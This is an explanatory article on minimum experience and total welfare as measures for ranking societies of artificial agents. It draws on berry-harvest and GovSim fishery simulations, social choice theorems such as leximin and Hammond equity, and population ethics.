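# Minimum experience and total welfare as outcome measures for societies of artificial agents

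## What the two measures are and where they come from

Minimum experience and total welfare are two numbers that researchers use to summarise how a society of artificial agents has fared. A society here is a group of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's outcomes. Each agent ends with a score, such as the resources it gathered or the health it has left. Minimum experience is the lowest of those scores, and total welfare is their sum. The two measures can rank two societies differently, because the society with the larger sum may also contain the agent with the lowest score. "Experience" here means the recorded score and does not imply that an agent feels anything.

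### Societies and their outcome vectors

A simple example is the berry harvest that Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) simulated in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, with four learning agents on a small grid with twelve berries. An agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent. Its health falls at every time step and rises when it eats, and it dies when its health reaches zero. In one version, each agent may pick berries only on its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others, so an agent with a poor plot does better if its neighbours learn to throw it berries. The experimenters recorded how many berries each agent ate and how long it could still live on its current health and the berries it carried.

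Other societies consist of language-model agents, programs that choose their actions by prompting a large language model. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a platform in which five such agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month every agent privately decides its catch, the catches become public, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double in number up to the limit. The five agents can take 10 tons each from a full lake indefinitely, but if they take more than 50 tons in total the stock starts to shrink, and below 5 tons it collapses for good. An agent's score is the tonnage it catches over a run of up to twelve months, so if all five take 10 tons a month for twelve months, each scores 120 tons. A later variant, in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), also lets the five agents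 write their own rules, under which they can penalise excessive catches, move resources between members or exile a member.

However different the agents, the evaluator ends up with the same kind of object: a list of scores, one per agent. This list is the outcome vector, written u = (u1, ..., un) for a society of n agents. Three invented societies of four agents each will serve as the running example:

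- A = (10, 10, 10, 10)
- B = (6, 14, 16, 20)
- C = (1, 25, 25, 25)

Sometimes an evaluator can rank two such lists just by comparing them entry by entry. A change from u to v is a Pareto improvement when vi ≥ ui for every agent i and vi > ui for at least one, that is, when somebody gains and nobody loses. Moving from A to (10, 10, 10, 12) is a Pareto improvement. No move among A, B and C is one, because the first agent loses 4 points going from A to B and another 5 going from B to C, and the other three agents lose points in every move in the opposite direction. Most interesting comparisons also involve both gains and losses, so an evaluator needs a summary that can weigh one agent's loss against another's gain.

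### The measures and the rules built on them

The minimum experience of a society is

min(u) = the smallest of u1, ..., un,

and its total welfare is

W(u) = u1 + u2 + ... + un.

Average welfare is W(u)/n. The total and the average always rank societies of the same size in the same order, but they may rank societies of different sizes differently. For example, a society of five agents with 9 points each has a higher total than A (45 against 40) but a lower average (9 against 10).

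Papers usually call the total "social welfare", but they scale it differently. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) sums rewards over all players and rounds, then rescales the total so that 0 is the worst the game allows and 1 is the best. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the GovSim fishery, reports the average gain per agent. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides the sum by the length of the episode. Figures from different papers are therefore seldom directly comparable.

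A third common statistic, the Gini index, describes how unequal the scores are:

G(u) = (sum of |ui − uj| over all ordered pairs i, j) / (2n × W(u)).

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 when all agents have the same score and (n − 1)/n when one agent has everything. That maximum is 0.75 for four agents and approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. Many papers report 1 − G and call it equality, so that higher is better. GovSim labels this score "(In)equality", so readers have to check the formula to see whether a higher value means more or less equality.

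| Society | Outcome vector | Minimum | Total | Average | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 10, 10, 10) | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| B | (6, 14, 16, 20) | 6 | 56 | 14 | 0.20 |
| C | (1, 25, 25, 25) | 1 | 76 | 19 | 0.24 |

A measure becomes a rule when an evaluator uses it to rank societies. Maximin prefers the society with the higher minimum experience, so it ranks u above v when min(u) > min(v). The utilitarian rule prefers the society with the higher total, so it ranks u above v when W(u) > W(v). Maximin gives the order A, B, C, and the utilitarian rule gives C, B, A. The two rules order every pair of these societies in opposite ways, and such a pair is called a rank reversal.

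Both rules leave out a lot of information. Maximin would still rank A above C even if the three richer agents in C had 25,000 points each. The utilitarian rule ranks B equal to (1, 14, 16, 25), where the poorest agent has 5 points fewer than in B and the richest has 5 more.

Maximin also treats A and (10, 10, 10, 12) as equally good because they have the same minimum, even though the second is a Pareto improvement on the first. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest entries, then the third-lowest, and so on until two entries differ. The vector with the higher entry at that point ranks higher. Leximin therefore ranks (10, 10, 10, 12) above A on the fourth comparison. It also ranks (6, 15, 15, 15) above B, because the second-worst agent has 15 instead of 14, although B's total is 5 points higher.

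Is there any general reason to expect that a single function of the scores will do? Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, set out a theorem from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective ranking. Take a rule that turns any set of individual scores into a complete and consistent ranking of at least three possible outcomes, and impose three conditions:

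1. An outcome that is strictly better for every agent ranks higher.
2. The ranking of two outcomes depends only on the agents' scores in those two outcomes.
3. Arbitrarily small changes in the scores cannot overturn a strict ranking.

Under these conditions, a single continuous function of the agents' scores reproduces the whole ranking. The minimum and the total both satisfy the conditions. The theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other, but it shows what is wrong with some alternatives.

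Leximin fails the third condition. It ranks (6, 15, 15, 15) above B, but if B's poorest agent had 6.001 points instead of 6, it would rank B higher, because the lowest entries would no longer tie. This sensitivity is a problem when simulation data are noisy. The Gini index fails the first condition, which is more serious. Hall and colleagues compare two agents who bear costs of 1 and 2 with two agents who bear costs of 3 each. The Gini index is 1/6 in the first case and 0 in the second, so someone who ranked outcomes by low inequality would choose the second, in which each agent bears a higher cost. The Gini index is useful to report, but it is a poor rule for ranking outcomes.

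Piatti and colleagues hold that no single scalar can track the whole state of a game with mixed incentives, and they report survival time, survival rate, total gain, efficiency, equality and over-usage side by side. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of fisheries and similar commons under a dominant agent, also reports survival, total payoff and equality. Reporting several metrics is good practice, but none of GovSim's metrics is the minimum, and readers cannot work it out from the others. For example, the vector (8, 10, 18, 20) has the same total (56) and Gini index (0.196) as B, but its minimum is 8, while B's is 6.

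### Origins

Total welfare is the older measure. The English utilitarian philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill judged actions and institutions by the total happiness they produce, and the economist John Harsanyi later derived a weighted sum of individual utilities from assumptions about rational choice under risk. The American philosopher John Rawls opposed this tradition and focused on the worst-off person, most fully in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose principles that protect those in the lowest position.

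Rawls's claim was narrower than the rule now named after him. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a paper in welfare economics, points out that he applied maximin only to what he called primary goods, roughly the things anyone would want whatever their other aims, and not to the rest of a person's material circumstances. A count of berries or fish is arguably closer to a measure of primary goods than a composite well-being score is.

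Both measures reached multi-agent research, the branch of computer science that studies interacting software agents, well before language models did. In *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems*, Endriss and Maudet treated such a system as an "artificial society". They defined utilitarian social welfare as the sum of the agents' utilities and egalitarian social welfare as the utility of the worst-off agent. They observed that their colleagues had widely used only the sum and Pareto optimality, the state in which no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. They also adapted Rawls's thought experiment to ask the owner of a software agent what principles a society should follow before the owner would let the agent negotiate there on their behalf.

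The phrase "minimum experience" is more recent. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a study of agents that decide whom to tell about their users' whereabouts, reported improvements in "the minimum experience for any user in the society" and in the users' average experience. The scores were for simulated users, not for the agents, and the paper's metrics section called the minimum "worst individual experience" and the mean "social experience". Woodgate and colleagues, including Ajmeri, later used minimum experience as the name of a metric, defined it as the "lowest individual experience across the society", and listed it beside social welfare and the Gini index.

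The vocabulary has not settled since, and a search for "minimum experience" alone will miss most of the relevant literature. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), on agents that allocate medical resources, calls its lowest patient score a Rawlsian minimum guarantee. "Egalitarian" is the label most likely to mislead. Endriss and Maudet use it for the minimum, but Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, use egalitarianism to mean minimising disparity between stakeholders, which is closer to what the Gini coefficient measures. Papers that appeal to maximin do not always compute a minimum. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) defines a fair society by Rawls's criterion but assesses its simulated vehicles, which wait to cross an intersection, by high percentiles of delay and by the Gini coefficient.

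### Outcome measure and training objective

The minimum and the sum can each serve as an outcome measure or a training objective. Evaluators use an outcome measure to assess how a society turned out, while a learning algorithm trains agents to increase a training objective. Papers do not always distinguish these uses clearly, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge the evidence.

The berry harvest uses the minimum both as a training reward and as an outcome measure, but in different forms. During training, an agent in the Rawlsian society receives an extra reward of 0.4 when its action raises the lowest well-being in the group, and loses 0.4 when it could have raised that minimum but didn't. The learning algorithm adds this bonus or penalty to the ordinary rewards for foraging, eating, throwing berries and surviving, and the agent learns to increase the total. The bonus depends only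 on whether the minimum rose, so an agent receives the same bonus for lifting the worst-off agent from 1 to 2 as for lifting it from 1 to 9.

The outcome measure is the level of the lowest score. Woodgate and colleagues computed it the same way for the Rawlsian society and for a comparison society whose agents had trained without the bonus. They also cut the Rawlsian agents' rewards for foraging and eating from 1.0 to 0.8, so that the bonus would not simply give them more reward.

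Other designers train on the minimum directly. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists, among several possible objectives, choosing a joint policy π (a rule for how all the agents act) to maximise min(J1(π), ..., Jn(π)), where Ji(π) is the reward agent i can expect under π. If a society trained this way shows a high minimum, the evaluator learns mainly that the training worked. The total is a better test of whether the training lowered welfare overall.

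GovSim has no such objective. Piatti and colleagues took existing language models, gave every agent the same instructions, worded to encourage neither cooperation nor greed, and calculated the metrics afterwards from the catches. An evaluator using this procedure does not have to use the same metrics, and anyone who has the individual catches can compute the minimum as easily as the total.

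## Choosing whose experience to record and what to record

Both measures depend heavily on what the evaluator puts into the outcome vector. The evaluator has to choose whose outcomes to include, which quantity to record, when to record it, and how to treat agents that die or join during a run.

### Agents, principals and bystanders

The agents in the berry harvest act only for themselves, so one score per agent is the obvious choice, but many deployed agents act for somebody else. Murukannaiah and colleagues use the word stakeholder for any person or organisation with an interest in a system, and principal for a stakeholder who also makes decisions in it, usually with the help of a software agent. In a hospital's patient-transfer system, the nurses and physicians are principals, but the patient generally is not. If an evaluator records only how well each clinician's agent does its job, the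 minimum can be high while a patient waits for hours, because the vector has no entry for the patient.

An entry may also stand for a group, such as a household, a firm or a team of agents. Suppose an evaluator pairs up the agents in societies A and C and records each pair's average. A = (10, 10, 10, 10) becomes (10, 10). C = (1, 25, 25, 25) becomes (13, 25) however the agents are paired, because the poorest agent always has a partner with 25 points. C now ranks higher under maximin, although A ranked higher when every agent had its own entry. Under the utilitarian rule, C ranks higher either way. Averaging within groups is reasonable only if the members share what they have.

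### Reward, resources and well-being

Reward is the easiest quantity to record, because the learning algorithm already computes it. But it includes incentives that the designer added to shape behaviour. An agent in the berry harvest earns 0.5 points for each berry it throws to another agent, so one that threw ten berries and ate none would gain 5 points from the throws while its health declined. Rewards may also differ between the societies being compared. Picking and eating ten berries earns 20 points in the comparison society but 16 in the Rawlsian one, because the Rawlsian society gives lower rewards for foraging and eating.

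Woodgate and colleagues assessed outcomes by berries eaten and remaining life instead, and calculated the second with a well-being index:

well-being = (health + 0.1 × berries carried) / 0.01

Eating a berry raises health by 0.1 and each time step lowers it by 0.01, so the index is an estimate of how many steps ("days" in the paper) the agent has left to live. An agent that starts with 5.0 health and no berries has 500 steps left, and each berry it picks adds 10.

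The formula counts a berry in the bag the same as a berry already eaten. Eating therefore leaves the index unchanged, and throwing a berry moves 10 steps from one agent to another without changing the total. An agent that hoards berries can have a high well-being score even if it has eaten none.

How carried berries are counted can also decide which agent is worst off. Suppose agent P has 0.30 health and no berries, while agent Q has 0.10 health and three berries. If each berry counts in full, P has 30 steps left and Q has 40, so P is worse off. A designer who thought that agents often die before eating what they carry might count each berry at half its value. Q would then have 25 steps left and be worse off than P.

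Dividing by the rate of decay matters less here because all four agents lose health at the same rate, so the division only changes the units. If Q lost health twice as fast as P, its 40 steps would become 20, and it would again be worse off than P.

The settings Woodgate and colleagues list do not seem to fit their published scores. An episode lasts at most 50 steps and ends early only when every agent has died. An agent with 500 steps to live cannot starve in that time, yet the average episode on the allotments lasted 47 to 48 steps. The average minimum well-being was also about 7 to 11, not the several hundred that these settings imply. The experiments may have used other settings, or the scores may be on another scale. The two societies may still be comparable with each other, but a score of 7 may not mean that an agent was seven steps from death.

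### The final state, the running total and the lowest point

An agent's fortunes change during a run, so the evaluator also needs a way to turn its history into one number. Suppose three agents have the following scores over four steps:

| Agent | Scores at steps 1 to 4 | Final state | Running total | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 9, 9, 3 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Y | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
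| Z | 9, 1, 9, 9 | 9 | 28 | 1 |

X is worst off by final state, Y by running total and Z by lowest point. The final state depends heavily on when the run stops. If this run had stopped after step 3, Y would have been worst off instead of X. A running total suits things that agents consume, such as berries. The lowest point suits health, because an agent that comes close to zero has nearly died even if it recovers later.

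Economists who measure poverty face a similar choice. In *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003) compare a person's income in each period of life with that period's poverty line, and a surplus in one period does not cancel a shortfall in another. With a poverty line of 4 points, X falls short by 1 at step 4 and Z by 3 at step 2. Y never falls short, although it has the lowest running total.

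For the minimum, the order of calculation matters as well. The result is 20 if the evaluator adds up each agent's scores and takes the lowest sum, but 5 + 1 + 5 + 3 = 14 if the evaluator takes the lowest score at each step and adds those up. The second figure is not any one agent's total, because Y, Z and X each have the lowest score at some point. Total welfare is 78 in either order.

### Agents that die or leave

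Suppose the outcome vector is (1, 6, 7, 8) and the agent with 1 point dies. An evaluator who counts only living agents now records (6, 7, 8). The minimum has risen from 1 to 6 and the average from 5.5 to 7, while the total has fallen from 22 to 21. Maximin ranks the society higher after the death, although no survivor has gained anything. Exile has the same effect, so agents that can expel members could raise the minimum by removing the poorest.

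The same problem can arise in training. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, give agents extra rewards when an action improves the group's total, minimum or equality. They define the group as the living agents. Taken literally, the formula for the minimum would reward a survivor when its worst-off neighbour dies. Their outcome metrics use the berries each agent has accumulated by the end of the episode, which avoids the problem if they include dead agents' totals.

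Kanbur and Mukherjee identified the same flaw in standard measures of poverty, which fall when a poor person dies. They propose keeping people in the calculation until the end of a normal lifespan, such as 80 years. In a society with one rich person and one poor person alive at any time, where the rich live to 80 and the poor to 40, half of the living are poor. Counting the poor person who died early raises the share to two out of three. Kanbur and Mukherjee call the choice of whom to include "deeply normative". The choice is easier in a simulation with a fixed starting group, because the evaluator can include every agent that began the run, but the evaluator still has to decide what score to give the agents that died.

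| Treatment of the dead agent | Outcome vector | Minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | (6, 7, 8) | 6 | 21 |
| Score it at zero | (0, 6, 7, 8) | 0 | 21 |
| Freeze its last score | (1, 6, 7, 8) | 1 | 22 |

Scoring the dead at zero ensures that a death never raises the minimum, provided that no living agent can score below zero. If penalties can push an agent to −3, its death would still count as an improvement. The minimum also becomes less informative, because it is 0 whether one agent dies or three, and whether they die at the first step or the last.

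Freezing the last score keeps more information but does not count death as a loss. If the agent with 8 points had died instead, the vector would not have changed. In the berry harvest, an agent that starved with two berries in its bag would still be scored as having 20 steps left to live. *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy* points out that one can assign the dead a lower income than they had in life, because early death is itself a major deprivation. A proposal presented at the Tinbergen Institute assumes only that a person who died prematurely is not better off than a poor person. Under that assumption, a dead agent should not keep a score of 8 if 8 is a good score for the living.

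The score assigned to dead agents can matter a good deal. Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2016) applied Kanbur and Mukherjee's correction to old-age poverty in 11 European economies and found that its effect varied with the income they assigned to the dead. The correction also assumes that the living would have had the same incomes if the dead had survived. This is doubtful in a shared berry patch, where an agent's death leaves more berries for the others.

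The remaining option is to leave dead agents out and report survival separately. This avoids having to score death, but the evaluator then has two numbers and no rule for combining them, so it is unclear whether a minimum of 6 with three of four agents surviving is better than a minimum of 4 with all four alive. For survival, both berry studies report the length of the episode, which runs until the last agent dies or time runs out. If three agents died at step 5 and the fourth lived to the end, the society would still get the highest possible figure. Reporting each agent's survival time would be more informative.

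A sensible default is to keep every starting agent in the vector, compute the minimum twice, and report survival times alongside the results. One calculation gives agents a score of zero after they die, and the other freezes their scores at death. If the two calculations rank a pair of societies differently, the ranking depends on how bad the evaluator considers death to be.

Scoring whole lives instead of moments removes part of the difficulty. In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) discusses the objection that average welfare favours the early death of anyone below the average. He replies that an early death usually makes a person's life as a whole worse, so it lowers an average of lifetime scores. The same holds for agents. If an agent dies after eating 9 berries when it would otherwise have eaten 12, its score is 9 instead of 12. Provided the others' scores stay the same, its death lowers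 the total and the average and cannot raise the minimum.

But lifetime scores do not help if the evaluator recalculates their average at each step over whoever is alive. In Grill's example, one person lives 80 years with a lifetime score of 90, and another either lives 80 years with a score of 50 or dies at 70 with a score of 48. If the second person lives to 80, the yearly averages add up to 80 × 70 = 5,600. If that person dies at 70, they add up to 70 × 69 + 10 × 90 = 5,730, so the early death again appears to be an improvement. Grill avoids this by counting each life once, in the period when it begins.

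### Societies of different sizes

It is less clear how an evaluator should treat additional agents. Suppose a fifth agent with 3 points joins society A and the other four keep their 10 points each. The total rises from 40 to 43, the average falls from 10 to 8.6 and the minimum falls from 10 to 3. Whether such an addition is an improvement is a central question in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys the main answers and finds serious objections to each.

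Adding any agent with a positive score raises total welfare, so enough barely positive scores can outweigh a few high ones. For example, 41 agents with 1 point each have a higher total than A. Philosophers call the human version of this result the Repugnant Conclusion. It matters in practice for software because an operator who can easily copy agents could raise the total without improving any agent's outcome.

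The total also depends on where zero is set. Greaves notes that population ethics usually sets zero at the point where a life becomes worth living, but a count of berries has no such point. Five agents with 9 points each have a higher total than A, but if the evaluator subtracts 6 points from every score, their total becomes 15 and A's becomes 16, so A ranks higher. If both societies had the same number of agents, the subtraction would not change the ranking.

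Average welfare avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it can favour adding an agent with a negative score over adding agents with positive scores, a result that philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding ten agents with 5 points each to A lowers the average to about 6.4, while adding one agent with −5 points lowers it only to 7.

The minimum gives no weight to the number of agents. Zuber (2018) observes in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism* that maximin ranks a single person above any population whose worst-off member has less. One agent with 11 points would rank above a million agents with 10 each. Zuber's alternative multiplies a positive minimum by a weight that grows with the number of agents, and leaves a zero or negative minimum unchanged. One family of weights he uses is (1 − θⁿ)/(1 − θ), where n is the number of agents and θ is between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.5, the weight is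 1 for one agent and 1.875 for four, and it always stays below 2. A, with four agents and a minimum of 10, then scores 18.75 and ranks above the single agent with 11. No number of agents with a minimum of 5 could overtake A, because their score would stay below 10.

Another approach sets a critical level, which an additional agent's score must exceed to count as an improvement. The critical-level version of total welfare subtracts that level from every score before adding. With a level of 5, A is worth 20, and adding the agent with 3 points reduces this to 18. A drawback of a high critical level is that adding agents with lower but still positive scores counts as a loss. Greaves shows that any positive critical level leads to a version of the Sadistic Conclusion.

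Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, derive critical-level rules of this kind with an axiom they call independence of the utilities of the dead. Roughly, a choice between two futures should not depend on how well life went for people who are already dead in both. Maximin violates this axiom if the evaluator includes the scores of the dead. Once one agent has died with a score of 0, the minimum is 0 in every future where nobody scores below zero, so maximin ranks all those futures equally, however well the survivors do.

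Leximin can still distinguish those futures, because it compares the remaining agents after the tie. *Leximin population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) uses the same axiom to derive a critical-level version of leximin for societies of different sizes. Zuber objects that this rule ranks any population, however well off, below a population that has one more member and where everyone is barely above the critical level. With a critical level of 5, five agents with 5.1 points each would rank above A.

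An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by comparing only societies that start with the same number of agents, which also removes the tendency of larger groups to have lower minimums by chance. This is not enough if agents can copy themselves during a run, because the number of agents is then part of the outcome and the evaluator has to decide whether additional agents have any value.

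## Checking that agents' scores can be compared

An outcome vector lists the agents' scores together, but 4 points for one agent may not mean the same as 4 points for another. Maximin and the utilitarian rule depend on different comparisons between agents, so a mismatch of scales can make one rule give wrong results without affecting the other.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 score 4 and 5 in society X, and 2 and 9 in society Y. Agent 1 does better in X and agent 2 does better in Y. The total is 9 in X and 11 in Y, so the utilitarian rule ranks Y higher. The minimum is 4 in X and 2 in Y, so maximin ranks X higher.

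### Levels and gains

To apply maximin, we have to find the worst-off agent in each society, which requires comparing agents' levels. We need to know that agent 1 with 4 points is worse off than agent 2 with 5, but not by how much. The utilitarian rule requires comparing gains and losses, so we need to know that agent 2's gain of 4 points from moving to Y is larger than agent 1's loss of 2. We can make that comparison without knowing which agent is worse off.

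An evaluator who knows how much health each agent gained during a run, but not how much it had at the start, can compare the agents' gains but not their levels. If the evaluator knows only whether each agent is healthy, hungry or starving, they can compare only levels.

Changing the scales in the example shows which rule depends on what:

| Change to the scores | X | Y | Total prefers | Minimum prefers |
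|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 5) | (2, 9) | Y (11 to 9) | X (4 to 2) |
| Multiply agent 2's scores by 0.25 | (4, 1.25) | (2, 2.25) | X (5.25 to 4.25) | Y (2 to 1.25) |
| Add 10 to agent 1's scores | (14, 5) | (12, 9) | Y (21 to 19) | Y (9 to 5) |
| Take natural logarithms of all scores | (1.39, 1.61) | (0.69, 2.20) | X (3.00 to 2.89) | X (1.39 to 0.69) |

Multiplying one agent's scores changes both their level and the size of its gains and losses relative to the other agent's, and here it reverses the ranking of X and Y on both measures. Adding 10 to agent 1's scores leaves every gain and loss unchanged, so the total is still higher in Y. But agent 2 is now the worst off in both societies, so the minimum is also higher in Y. Taking logarithms of the four original scores keeps them in the same order, so the minimum is still higher in X. But logarithms shrink differences between high scores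 more than differences between low ones. Agent 2's gain is then 0.59, less than agent 1's loss of 0.69, so the total is also higher in X.

A designer who sets an agent's rewards often has no reason to choose one scale over another. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number, or adding a constant to its final score, does not change which strategy earns it the most. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, point out that making such changes separately to each player's scores also leaves a game's Nash equilibria the same. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the agents' behaviour whether their reward scales match. If the scales differ, neither the minimum nor the total of the rewards means much.

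An example from Endriss and Maudet shows how easy it is to assume, without noticing, that agents use the same scale. Bob has a glass, which he values at 3, and Mary has a bottle of wine, which she values at 7. If they swap, Bob values the wine at 12 and Mary values the glass at 5. The lowest utility rises from 3 to 5, so the egalitarian measure improves. But if Mary had expressed the same preferences in numbers half as large, she would value the wine at 3.5 and the glass at 2.5. The swap would then lower the minimum from 3 to 2.5, though it would still raise the total, from 6.5 to 14.5. When agents represent different owners, as Endriss and Maudet envisage, nothing ensures that the owners use the same scale. An owner might even understate all its utilities to make its agent look worst off.

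### What follows from each kind of comparison

Social choice theorists turned these observations into theorems, building on the work of the economist Amartya Sen. In *On Weights and Measures*, Sen (1977) describes the usual conditions on a social ranking as ways of making certain information "inadmissible". An evaluator can apply this idea by listing the changes to the scores that should make no difference and requiring the ranking to stay the same under all of them. The longer the list, the less information the ranking can use.

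D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, set out the main possibilities. In simplified form, they are:

| What the evaluator can compare between agents | Changes that must not affect the ranking |
|---|---|
| Neither levels nor gains | A different increasing function for each agent |
| Levels only | The same increasing function for every agent |
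| Gains only | A different added constant for each agent, and the same positive multiplier for all |
| Levels and gains | The same added constant and the same positive multiplier for all |

They combine each possibility with three conditions that both the utilitarian rule and leximin satisfy:

- **Independence:** the ranking of two societies depends only on the agents' scores in those two.
- **Strong Pareto:** every Pareto improvement ranks higher.
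- **Anonymity:** exchanging the agents' names makes no difference.

The theorems also assume that there are at least three possible societies and that the agents' scores could take any values.

**Neither comparison.** If the evaluator can compare neither levels nor gains, no rule satisfies all three conditions. Suppose that, in the example, each of agent 1's scores s becomes 2s + 1 and each of agent 2's becomes 0.5s − 0.5. X becomes (9, 2), which is Y with the agents' names exchanged, and Y becomes (5, 4), which is X with the names exchanged. If X ranked above Y before the rescaling, it would still have to rank above Y afterward, but anonymity would then require Y to rank above X. The same contradiction arises if Y ranks above X.

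The only other possibility is a tie, which strong Pareto rules out. If X tied with Y, then (3, 5) would tie with Y too, because rescaling agent 1's scores separately can turn 4 into 3 and leave 2 unchanged. X would then tie with (3, 5), although it is a Pareto improvement on (3, 5). This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. As d'Aspremont and Gevers state it, independence and strong Pareto leave only dictatorial rules, under which one particular agent's preference always prevails.

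D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a common zero point adds no usable information if each agent can still have its own multiplier and scores may be positive or negative. If all scores are positive and zero has a fixed meaning, one option is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. Giving each agent a separate multiplier cannot change how this product, called Nash welfare, ranks two societies.

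**Gains only.** If the evaluator can compare gains but not levels, only the utilitarian rule satisfies the three conditions. The example illustrates the proof. Take a third society V = (4, 7), which has the same total as Y = (2, 9). Each agent's zero is arbitrary, so the evaluator can subtract 2 from agent 1's scores and 7 from agent 2's without changing the ranking. Y becomes (0, 2) and V becomes (2, 0). These differ only in which agent has the 2 points, so by anonymity they are equally good, and so are Y and V. V is a Pareto improvement on X = (4, 5), so Y ranks above X. In larger societies, repeatedly sorting the scores and subtracting in this way reduces any two vectors with equal totals to zeros.

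This proof depends mainly on the freedom to shift each agent's zero. Such shifts can change which agents count as badly off, so the evaluator cannot give an agent extra weight for being badly off. The theorem's assumptions therefore already include the utilitarian rule's indifference to distribution, as d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge.

If the evaluator can compare levels but not gains, the same three conditions lead to leximin when combined with separability and minimal equity. Separability requires that agents with the same score in both societies not affect the ranking. Minimal equity rules out leximax, which gives priority to the best-off agent.

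The argument relies on the requirement that applying the same increasing function to every score leave the ranking unchanged. In the example, the evaluator knows only the order of the four scores, 2, 4, 5 and 9. An increasing function could turn them into 2, 2.1, 3 and 9,000, so the evaluator must give the same verdict on X and Y as on (2.1, 3) and (2, 9,000). Either the worse-off agent wins in every conflict of this form or the better-off agent does, whatever the sizes of the gains and losses. Minimal equity rules out the second possibility, so the worse-off agent always wins.

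The theorem supports leximin but not maximin, which fails two of the conditions. Maximin violates strong Pareto, as its tie between A and (10, 10, 10, 12) showed. It also violates separability, because adding a third agent with 1 point in both X and Y would make maximin rank X and Y equally, just as a dead agent's score of 0 can.

The utilitarian rule also satisfies separability and minimal equity, and D'Aspremont and Gevers conclude that the two rules differ only in the information they use. An evaluator could therefore use leximin when only levels are comparable and the total when only gains are. Many simulations, however, record quantities that allow both comparisons. A count of berries, for example, shows both which agent has fewer and which gained more. Neither theorem singles out a rule in such cases, because each assumes that the evaluator must ignore one of the two comparisons. D'Aspremont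 and Gevers considered full comparability the only natural assumption once comparisons between individuals are allowed, and left open which other rules would then qualify.

Sen similarly argues in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* that being able to add up scores does not oblige anyone to rank societies by their total. In an imaginary conversation, one speaker assigns scores of (2, 5) to one society and (0, 10) to another, accepts that the gaps between these scores are meaningful, and still recommends the first despite its lower total.

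### Hammond's equity condition

Another derivation of leximin relies on a moral principle instead of a limit on information. The economist Peter Hammond considered pairs of societies in which two agents prefer different societies and everyone else is equally well off in both. If one of the two agents is worse off than the other in both societies, his equity condition requires that the society the worse-off agent prefers rank at least as high. X and Y are such a pair. Agent 1 has the lower score in both and does better in X, so Y cannot rank above X.

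Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies this equity condition, anonymity and strong Pareto, as Bosmans and Ooghe state the theorem. The equity condition rules out the utilitarian rule, which satisfies the other two conditions but prefers Y.

Sen's short proof for two agents inserts a third society, Z = (2.5, 3), between X and Y. Agent 1 is worse off than agent 2 in both Z and Y and does better in Z than in Y, so Z ranks at least as high as Y. Both agents do better in X than in Z, so X ranks above Z and therefore above Y. The first step shows how strong the condition is, because it lets a gain of half a point for agent 1 make up for a loss of 6 points for agent 2.

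How serious this objection is depends on whether the scores let the evaluator compare one agent's gain with another's loss. If they don't, it is meaningless to say that agent 2 loses more than agent 1 gains, and Sen argues that the objection then fails. If they do, an evaluator who accepts the condition has to justify ignoring that comparison.

In larger groups the condition becomes more extreme. Starting from society C = (1, 25, 25, 25), an evaluator can apply it to the poorest agent and one richer agent at a time:

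(1, 25, 25, 25) → (2, 11, 25, 25) → (3, 11, 11, 25) → (4, 11, 11, 11)

Each step affects only two agents, raising the poorest by 1 point and lowering one other by 14. The equity condition ranks each new society at least as high as the one before, so the last society ranks at least as high as C, although three of the four agents are much worse off and the total has fallen from 76 to 37.

Sen considers this move from two agents to many the weakest part of the case for leximin. He finds it reasonable to give priority to the worse off of two people when nobody can compare their gains, but doubts that one person's interests should prevail against everyone else's in a population of a billion. But *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) shows that a principle of equity that governs all two-person conflicts also governs every choice, if welfare functions are unrestricted and the ranking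 of two options does not depend on other options. An evaluator who wants to protect the worst-off agent without extending the principle to every choice has to reject it even for some conflicts between two agents.

### Putting scores on a common scale

The simplest way to make scores comparable is to record a physical quantity in the same unit for every agent, such as tons of fish or steps left to live. Both levels and gains of the quantity itself can then be compared across agents. D'Aspremont and Gevers note a similar argument for measuring utility by consumption when there is no risk, which is that no other convention can be supported with hard evidence.

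But the same quantity may not benefit each agent equally. D'Aspremont and Gevers cite Sen's objection that people differ in how much they can do with the same goods, often through no fault of their own. A count of berries, for example, overstates how well an agent is doing if its health falls faster than the others'.

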